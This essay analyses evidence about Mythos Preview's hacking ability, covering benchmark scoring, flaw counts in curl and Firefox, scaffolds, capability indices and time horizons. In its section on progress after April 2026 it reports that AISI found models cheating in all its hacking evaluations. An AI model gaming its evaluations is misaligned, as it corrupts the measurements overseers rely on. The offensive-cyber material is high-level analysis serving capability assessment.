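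Some benchmarks give a model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the scoring rules of about fifteen hacking benchmarks in an appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model gets eight attempts at each contract on an Anthropic benchmark of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), and sixteen attempts on OpenAI's internal cyber ranges. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 81% under the sixteen-attempt rule, so a headline score depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed.

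Repeated attempts also change what the Firefox result means. An exploit takes 100 attempts on average at a success rate of 1%, and about 1.4 at 72.4%. Mythos Preview costs roughly five times as much to use as Opus, according to Mowshowitz, so if the two models use similar amounts of text per attempt, each exploit became at least 14 times cheaper. That is a big change in cost, but Opus 4.6 could already produce exploits. Anyone willing to pay for several hundred attempts could expect a working exploit or two, which is what Anthropic got.

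This strategy needs an easy way to recognise the one success. Anthropic's setup for finding flaws used a standard tool that detects when a program misuses memory. Without such a check, a person has to read all 500 answers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended their reward programme for reported flaws after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports.

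The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and they may not be. Suppose a model can always hack one target in a hundred and can never hack the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but 500 attempts on a single target chosen at random still have only a 1% chance of success. More attempts help when success depends on chance, but not when the model lacks an idea the task requires.

Critics have asked which of these applied to Mythos Preview's best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The series of runs that found it cost up to $20,000 in total, and a separate series costing about $10,000 found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Zack Korman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was "extremely unconvinced" that Opus would have missed the OpenBSD flaw if Anthropic had spent $20,000 looking for it with that model. Mowshowitz challenges such sceptics to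 find new flaws of the same calibre with an older model, on a similar budget and timescale. That would be a much better test than finding the same flaws as Mythos Preview, because anyone looking for those already knows they exist.

### Spending

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before such models became widely available. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times the baseline in May.

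But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, enough for 5,000 series of runs like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw, at $20,000 each. The number of flaws people find is roughly the amount they search multiplied by the flaws found per unit of searching. If the 21 organisations had searched 3.6 times as much with tools no better than last year's, their count for May would have been about the same. Epoch AI gives this as a reason not to treat the spike as proof that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws, and adds that OpenAI was paying for similar work through its own programme.

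The count also depends on how fast people can process the flaws that models find, because a flaw enters the public record only after someone has checked and reported it. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws it had found. The totals for April and May therefore partly measure how quickly engineers worked through the backlog, and they will rise as late entries arrive.

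Some organisations saw a sharper change. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview. According to the essay, that is more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. These results show that the model is useful, but not how much of the increase it caused, because Mozilla didn't run an older model with the same effort at the same time.

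### The case of curl

curl comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its maintainers had searched it thoroughly with other AI tools before Mythos Preview arrived. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, writes that three earlier tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more security flaws. On 6 May he received a report of a Mythos Preview scan covering 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

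Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", and he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools did. Although he disputed the size of the leap from one model to the next, he was just as firm that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws and that any project that hasn't used them probably has many left to find.

Epoch AI takes the curl result as evidence that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. The penetration tester thinks it reflects curl more than AI, because curl has been scrutinized unusually closely and offers attackers fewer ways in than a browser or an operating system does. Later discoveries complicate both readings. At the end of May, Stenberg reported in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that twelve confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. The June release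 fixed 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old, according to Paganini (2026) in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. The single scan with Mythos Preview had therefore missed most of the flaws, and many researchers using many tools found the rest over several weeks.

Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by November. In May, the total for the project's whole history was 188. The number of confirmed flaws rose sharply, but as of late May the most recent high-severity one dated from October 2023. Stenberg describes the AI tools as finding more instances of familiar mistakes. Also in November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 security flaws in curl. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and judged 36 of the others to be ordinary bugs.

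That acceptance rate was low partly because curl's maintainers had decided to be stricter about what counts as a security flaw. Anthropic's own figures look much better. Experts it hired checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89% of them. But those reports covered different software, and the experts rated severity, while curl's maintainers decided whether each report described a security flaw at all. The number of flaws found depends on who is counting, so it is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving.

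### Scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its task and runs it repeatedly. People usually credit a result to the model, although much of it may be due to the scaffold.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much the scaffold contributed in one small case. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, look for them. The system found all nine when it used the full scaffold, which included hand-written search patterns, prepared test inputs and a tool for detecting memory errors. When the researchers switched off the hand-made parts, the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws and correctly located only two. Nearly all of the system's success therefore came from conventional software. The researchers had refined the scaffold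 through five versions against these same nine flaws, so they don't claim that it would do as well elsewhere. They do claim that the perfect score didn't measure the model's own ability.

Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a program built by Liu and colleagues that automatically searches for better scaffolds. One model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used. With an open-weight model and a week on 192 specialised chips, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed them all.

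A hacking result could therefore quadruple because somebody improved the scaffold. But the 89 tasks were not specifically about hacking, so better scaffolds may improve other kinds of computer work just as much. In that case the jump would reflect progress in what AI systems can do, though not in the models. Riegler's team did not vary the size of the model, and they avoid claiming that scaffolds matter more than models.

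The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to Mythos Preview is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight that he tried spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Of the eight models, one explained it fully, another partly explained it, and a third described the code as robust. Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in the whole system, not the model.

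The obvious objection is that Fort had done the hardest part for the models, since a flaw is far easier to find in a short passage when someone has said it probably contains one. Mythos Preview started with an entire codebase and little more than a request to find a security flaw. Fort gave his models the faulty function, and when he asked about the OpenBSD code, he told them to consider the arithmetic quirk that causes the flaw.

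A second problem emerged when a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the faulty version and the repaired one. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but only one correctly cleared the repaired code every time, and three called it vulnerable in every run. When a model gives the same verdict on faulty and sound code, its verdict carries no information. Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in a large codebase. If a scanner checked 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

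Fort had conceded in his original article that, because he supplied the code, his results were an upper limit on what the models could do unaided. He answered the objection by arguing that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way, by cutting a codebase into pieces and asking about each one. *System Over Model* describes his test of this, in which he wrote a deliberately simple scanner and ran cheap models over the complete FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the core parts of the two operating systems. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw again without any hints. The penetration tester points out that Fort did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw, the one that had separated strong models from weak ones in his first test.

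Two other security companies tried to settle the matter and reached opposite conclusions. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, found either flaw without extremely revealing hints, even though Semgrep had pointed them to the right files. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used those two models with a workflow that reviewed code in chunks, and concluded that the abilities Anthropic described were already available to the public. The disagreement is some evidence that scaffolds matter. However, all three companies sell security products or services, and each published a result that suits its business.

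AISLE has since produced better evidence than its experiments with small models. On 24 August, Stenberg announced that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report in curl. AISLE then ran its own system and sent in 29 reports, and within days the curl team had accepted six as security flaws, all of low severity, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Nobody had told the system where to look, and curl's maintainers judged the reports. The account doesn't compare what the searches cost, so AISLE may have outdone the most famous model because it had a better scaffold or because it searched harder.

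### Was the skill old and growing steadily?

Newport uses several of these points to argue against the alarm over Mythos Preview. He says the skill was old and had improved steadily, noting that GPT-4 could already exploit 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it in a 2024 study. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain Newport calls solid incremental progress. He adds that small models could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, citing Fort, Bruce Schneier and the head of Hugging Face.

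The 2024 study supports the first half of his argument better than the second. The skill was indeed old, but it had arrived in a jump with GPT-4. The previous model, GPT-3.5, exploited almost none of the same flaws. The CyberGym scores are also a weak measure of the latest change, because reproducing a known flaw is one of the easier tasks in hacking and Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score the benchmark allows. Even so, Mythos Preview failed half as often as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym.

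The three sources Newport cites amount to one piece of evidence, Fort's experiment, which left out the search. A reader pointed out beneath Newport's article that the head of Hugging Face was quoting that experiment. According to the penetration tester, Schneier also relied mainly on it when he called Mythos "marketing hype" in a video. The tester also found that Schneier is an adviser to AISLE.

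Epoch AI's analysis splits the question in two and largely supports Newport on one part, finding flaws. Epoch AI judges that earlier models were already very good at this, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. One test suggests a larger gain. When the security company XBOW had models look for flaws in websites by reading only the code, Mythos Preview did substantially better than GPT-5.5. But XBOW's benchmark is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm the details.

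Epoch AI finds a major advance in exploit development, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that his claim to match Mythos at finding flaws does not extend to writing exploits.

Long chains and all-or-nothing scoring also exaggerate progress most in exploit development, so the advance could partly be an effect of the scoring. This can be roughly checked, because Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to four sets of tests that it scored in different ways. Two of them, ExploitGym and Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark, count only complete successes, and the second allows eight attempts. For the other two, ExploitBench and the AI Security Institute's ranges, Epoch AI used the average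 share of stages or steps that a model completed. Mythos Preview made big gains on those as well, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the whole advance. Neither can more spending on Project Glasswing, because the index uses benchmark scores, not counts of flaws found in real software.

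## Whether hacking ability is rising faster than general ability

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in exploit development, but this compares the model only with earlier models' hacking ability. The leap suggests a broad acceleration only if other abilities jumped by about as much in April 2026.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single test can track general ability for long, because the best models soon reach the top of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

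score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. α_b is the slope, which is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73%, and models two, three and four units above it score 88%, 95% and 98%. The same gain in ability therefore raises the score much less near the top of the curve than in the middle.

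Nobody can observe ability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them all together from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. They choose the estimates that predict scores as close as possible to the real ones. This lets them compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. If one model was tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, the scores of models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is.

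The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its public index, where recent models score around 150.

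The best models' scores have risen in a fairly straight line, and the formula doesn't force this pattern because it contains no dates. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

GPT-6 Astra was still close to the line two years later. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and a rise of 14 points a year from there reaches about 167 by September 2026, the score Epoch AI gave Astra that month. If the line starts instead from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, it reaches only about 165, which would put Astra about two months ahead.

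A single score for general ability hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models do better on software benchmarks than their general scores predict, and worse in mathematics. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably lean toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. The index is therefore broader than a hacking test, but it covers much less than all cognitive work.

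### The hacking version of the index

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, published in June 2026, applies a modified form of this method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Its points are not the same unit as points on the general index, so it is more useful to compare the two in months. If a model is seven months ahead, the trend line would not have reached its score until seven months later.

By this measure, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. Even the low end of that interval puts Mythos Preview ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

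Some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Several published benchmark results came from that checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April.

The index is fragile because it has so little data. Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but only 71% on those with more than 25. Many hacking benchmarks have far fewer. XBOW published results for only six models on its test. Because there are so few benchmarks, the index also depends on how they are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any questions. The Cyber-ECI counts each of the four difficulty levels in AISI's capture-the-flag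 suite as a separate benchmark.

Saturation also makes ability hard to estimate, because a small error in a score near the top of a benchmark becomes a large error in estimated ability. On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 98% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on both Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and CyberGym, so those scores show that its ability is high but can't measure it precisely.

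Some benchmarks also contain tasks that no model could solve, because the description is too vague or the flaw can't be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI therefore assumed that a perfect model would score 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym. The assumed maximum score affects the ability estimate. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula puts its ability 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty when the maximum is 100%, 2.9 units when it is 95%, and 3.8 units when it is 92%. The assumption matters little for ExploitGym, since Epoch AI got similar results with any maximum of 50% or more. It is less confident about CyberGym, where it suspects that 95% is still too high.

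These weaknesses could make Mythos Preview's lead look smaller or larger than it is. Epoch AI left out the model's three complete runs of the Cooling Tower range, one of its clearest gains, because AISI had not published an average number of steps. But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks that few models do well on. If that happened with ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the first model to do well on them would look more capable than it is.

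### Mythos Preview's general score

As of May 2026, Epoch AI had not released an official score for Mythos Preview that would show how far ahead of the general trend it was, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outsiders couldn't run the tests themselves because Anthropic had withheld the model from the public.

Anthropic (2026) did publish its own scores in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's testing. It used an internal version of the index that follows the same method but adds private benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic published them only as a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read the values off it.

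On the chart, earlier Claude models form a steady line, and Mythos Preview is well above it. According to hugobowne's summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculated that progress was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast after the turning point as before it, depending on where the turning point is placed. The range is wide because the faster trend depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is easier to interpret. It places Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, which puts the model about five months ahead of that trend.

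Five months of general progress is close to the seven months that Epoch AI found for hacking, and well inside the interval of 3 to 13 months. On these figures, Mythos Preview was better than expected in general, including at hacking. But Anthropic's line includes only Claude models, and the result changes when other companies' models are added.

The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale to make that comparison. Earlier Claude models had consistently scored below OpenAI's best, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead of them. The jump was big for Anthropic but roughly in line with the industry's trend. Marcus relies on Naam's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when he writes that Mythos is "not actually far off trend". If that is right, nearly all of the seven-month lead was specific to hacking.

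Mowshowitz accepts the conversion but not Marcus's conclusion. In *Claude Mythos #3*, he argues that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. Claude models have weaknesses that lower their scores on the index, and he expects Mythos Preview to have the same ones. If it still matches its best rivals, it must have improved by more than the industry-wide graph suggests. He also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts whether Naam's conversion means anything.

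Mowshowitz does not entirely disagree with Marcus, though. Overall, he thinks Mythos Preview is on trend after allowing for the time that had passed and for its size, since it is larger than Anthropic's earlier models. He thinks Anthropic broke the trend by working out how to train a model of that size usefully.

The jump and the "on trend" reading both come from Anthropic's data and differ only in which models they compare. The industry-wide comparison is better for forecasting a takeoff, because a company catching up with its competitors doesn't make AI as a whole advance faster. Mowshowitz's point about weaknesses could still mean that the index underrates Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI found that Claude's score in mathematics, previously a weakness, was already within a point of its general score in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos Preview may just have fewer weaknesses than its predecessors.

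Opus 4.7, the next Claude model released after Mythos Preview was announced, is evidence against a lasting change of pace at Anthropic. It scored only about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in two months, but acknowledges that the larger model may have given a temporary boost or that the private benchmarks may have inflated the result. Moving to a larger model raises scores once, so to sustain the faster pace Anthropic would have to keep building larger models or find something else that helps as much.

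### Time horizons

Unlike an index score, a time horizon has an everyday meaning. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research nonprofit, popularized the measure with a set of mostly software tasks. METR records how long people take on each task, plots a model's success rate against that time, and fits an S-shaped curve through the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

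AISI applies the same idea to its narrow hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people describe their growth by a doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Using METR's data from about the same period, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software. Leaving out any single model puts the hacking estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two growth rates were too close to tell apart.

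A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate from METR's data that the doubling time for software fell from seven months to four in 2024.

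| Skill | Source of the estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Software | METR's data, cited by Ho and colleagues | 50% | Before the change in 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software | METR's data, cited by Ho and colleagues | 50% | After the change in 2024 | 4 months | 8 times |
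| Hacking | AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software | METR's data, analysed by AISI | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Progress in both fields sped up by a factor of about 1.7, and software improved slightly faster in each comparison. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for software since 2024. Until early 2026, hacking was not improving faster than software work, and anyone who had followed the software trend would have expected hacking to improve quickly too.

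These estimates depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget alone added 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's own rate. The AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new ones, but recent models gain most from larger budgets, so the limit probably hides some of their improvement. AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes "how fast the frontier appears to move".

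### What changed after April 2026

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the beginning of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit on tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Results like these can show that a model's horizon is long, but measuring how long would require harder tasks.

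METR had the same difficulty with software tasks. It gave Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Its figure for Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, which would grow to about 17 hours by April if the horizon doubles every four months. "At least 16 hours" is therefore consistent with Mythos Preview being on trend or far above it.

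Marcus objects to reading much into the 50% horizon because a worker who fails half the time is not reliable, and because the graph covers only software. He notes that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success rate. By his reasoning, the 80% trend is a better measure, and AISI has estimated it for software. Adding Mythos Preview to that data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. This is a slight acceleration, though one new model has a limited effect on a fitted trend.

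By December AISI was less cautious about hacking. When it announced that the two Astra models had solved Zero Energy, it called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, and AISI had so far tried only OpenAI's models on the range. AISI's forecasting record is more persuasive, because the models kept beating its predictions even as it raised them.

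CyScenarioBench, one of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI, gives a rough idea of the pace after April. It requires models to carry out a whole attack, and Irregular, which built it, told Epoch AI that scores from different companies are comparable. The best score in Epoch AI's list rose from 29.2% for Mythos Preview, released to partners in April, to 36.7% for Mythos 5 in June. In September, Irregular reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The same gain in ability raises scores more when they are near 50%, so the raw scores make the speedup look larger than it was. Converting them to ability with Ho and colleagues' formula, using a slope of 1, gives a gain of 0.34 units in the first two months and 0.91 in the next three, which means ability on this test grew about twice as fast per month in the later period.

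One benchmark with three models can't establish a trend. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some of the gains may come from models getting better at cheating. Still, hacking ability probably pulled ahead of its earlier trend in 2026, as CyScenarioBench, the Cyber-ECI and AISI's missed forecasts all suggest. The best general score, by contrast, stayed within a couple of months of its own trend.

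Hacking ability also improved outside the leading companies. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap would probably have widened if the jump in April had depended on a method that only Anthropic knew.

### Evidence of acceleration, or of speed

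A takeoff would be a rapid acceleration across many abilities, so it should push up the general index. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration by simulating a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. With a realistic amount of noise, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

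A test like that is more informative when it doesn't raise an alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of real doublings. Someone who gives a 10% chance that progress has doubled should raise this only to about 21% after an alarm, because an alarm is just 2.4 times as likely with a doubling (90%) as without one (38%). If there is no alarm, they should lower it to less than 2%, because that result is about six times as likely without a doubling as with one. Astra's score is close to the old line, as one would expect if general progress had not sped up, though it is not a formal run of the test.

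The best argument for discounting the hacking results is that hacking ability leapt while the general index stayed steady. Specialised training, or the threshold effects of long attacks, would produce that pattern without a takeoff. But the index can only show an acceleration that has already begun, and many people who worry about a takeoff think it is still a year or more away. A steady score in September 2026 is much weaker evidence against a later takeoff than against one already under way.

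Progress can also be very fast while the index rises at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises closely with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so equal steps on the index multiply the horizon by equal amounts. In their data, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, which makes the horizon 7.6 times as long each year. Their simple projection for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This projection assumes no acceleration, but AI systems that can do months of skilled work on their own might change AI research a great deal.

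General progress did accelerate, but before the hacking results. When Ho and colleagues ran their test on real scores, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an alarm. Epoch AI also finds a clear acceleration in several measures, which it links to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

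Marcus thinks it is a mistake to project any of these trends far ahead. A baby doubles its weight in its first months but doesn't keep doubling it, and AI could run short of chips, electricity or problems that can be formally checked. He is right that the curves alone don't show what is causing the growth. Ho and colleagues similarly say that their own projection would fail if the growth of computing power slowed, or if AI began to speed up AI research.

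Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore cite the general trend, with or without Mythos Preview. The hacking results would strengthen that case if hacking were a leading indicator, meaning that new abilities appear there first and then spread to other fields. If so, the general index should rise above its trend line some months after the jump in hacking. Five months after Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra was at most slightly above that line.

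## Whether hacking skill comes from general ability or from specialised training

An AI model can become better at hacking because it reasons and programs better in general, or because its developer trained it specifically on hacking. If the cause is general ability, a leap in hacking is a sign of progress elsewhere, because the same improvement should appear in other kinds of work. If the cause is specialised training, the leap mostly reflects how the developer spent its training budget, and the model may not have improved at other work at all.

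If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, models that get better at coding and reasoning should also get better at hacking, whoever makes them, and few models should be strong at one and weak at the other. If it comes from specialised training, such mismatches should be common, and developers should be able to raise or lower hacking skill separately from general ability.

Hacking skill can also come from the scaffold, as nearly all of it did in the experiment by Riegler and colleagues. But the scaffold is a poor explanation for the jump to Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they searched for flaws with the same simple scaffold they had used in earlier exercises.

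### Evidence for a general origin

Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, also make the most direct statement about where its hacking skill came from: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

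That is plausible, because both jobs require working out how a program behaves when it receives input its author never expected. But the two skills don't always improve together. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Perhaps Mythos Preview gained an ability that matters more for exploiting flaws than for fixing them. Or perhaps Opus 4.6 was not quite reliable enough for a long exploit, and a general improvement made its successor reliable enough.

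The word "explicitly" also means that a company could truthfully write that sentence if it had never set out to build a hacking model but had included security exercises among thousands of programming tasks. Large models also learn from public text and code, which contain decades of published flaws, fixes and tutorials. AI companies keep most details of their training secret, so outsiders can't check how much hacking practice a model had. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that it had no special programme to teach Mythos Preview to hack, but much weaker evidence that the model never practised hacking.

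The UK's AI Security Institute also raised the by-product explanation after it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute believes hacking skill increasingly comes from general improvements rather than explicit training. Digital Watch relays a more cautious version, that further increases could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The conditional version fits better with what the institute could know, since it can't tell from test scores how a company trained its model.

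Within weeks of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly the same scores on the institute's expert puzzles. This is some evidence that hacking skill comes from general ability, because both companies had been improving their models' coding and reasoning for years, and they would be unlikely to discover the same secret method of hacking training in the same month. But rival companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they could have adopted similar hacking exercises at about the same time. The near-tie rules out a trick that only Anthropic knew, but not specialised training at both companies.

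Other skills improved alongside hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models went from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. Over the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%, and they overtook PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Practising hacking is unlikely to teach a model to troubleshoot a failed biology experiment, so something broader was improving too. This is a good argument that general ability contributed to the long rise in hacking skill, but it can't show what caused the extra leap in April 2026, which came later.

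### Why hacking suits current training

Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A score that a program can assign automatically is called a verifiable reward. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber ranges suit reinforcement learning well because an exploit either triggers the flaw or fails.

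An unreliable check would ruin the training. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. Of every 10,000 attempts, the checker would accept 100 real successes and 495 failures, so about five-sixths of the rewards would go to failed attempts. Hacking largely avoids this problem when the flaw involves misuse of memory, because a standard tool detects the misuse as the program runs. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs checked this way, and all were real.

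Training also needs tasks at the right level. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task:

learning signal for one attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

If all attempts fail or all succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average squared signal is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.01 at 1%. At 1%, a group of 32 attempts has about a 72% chance of containing no successes.

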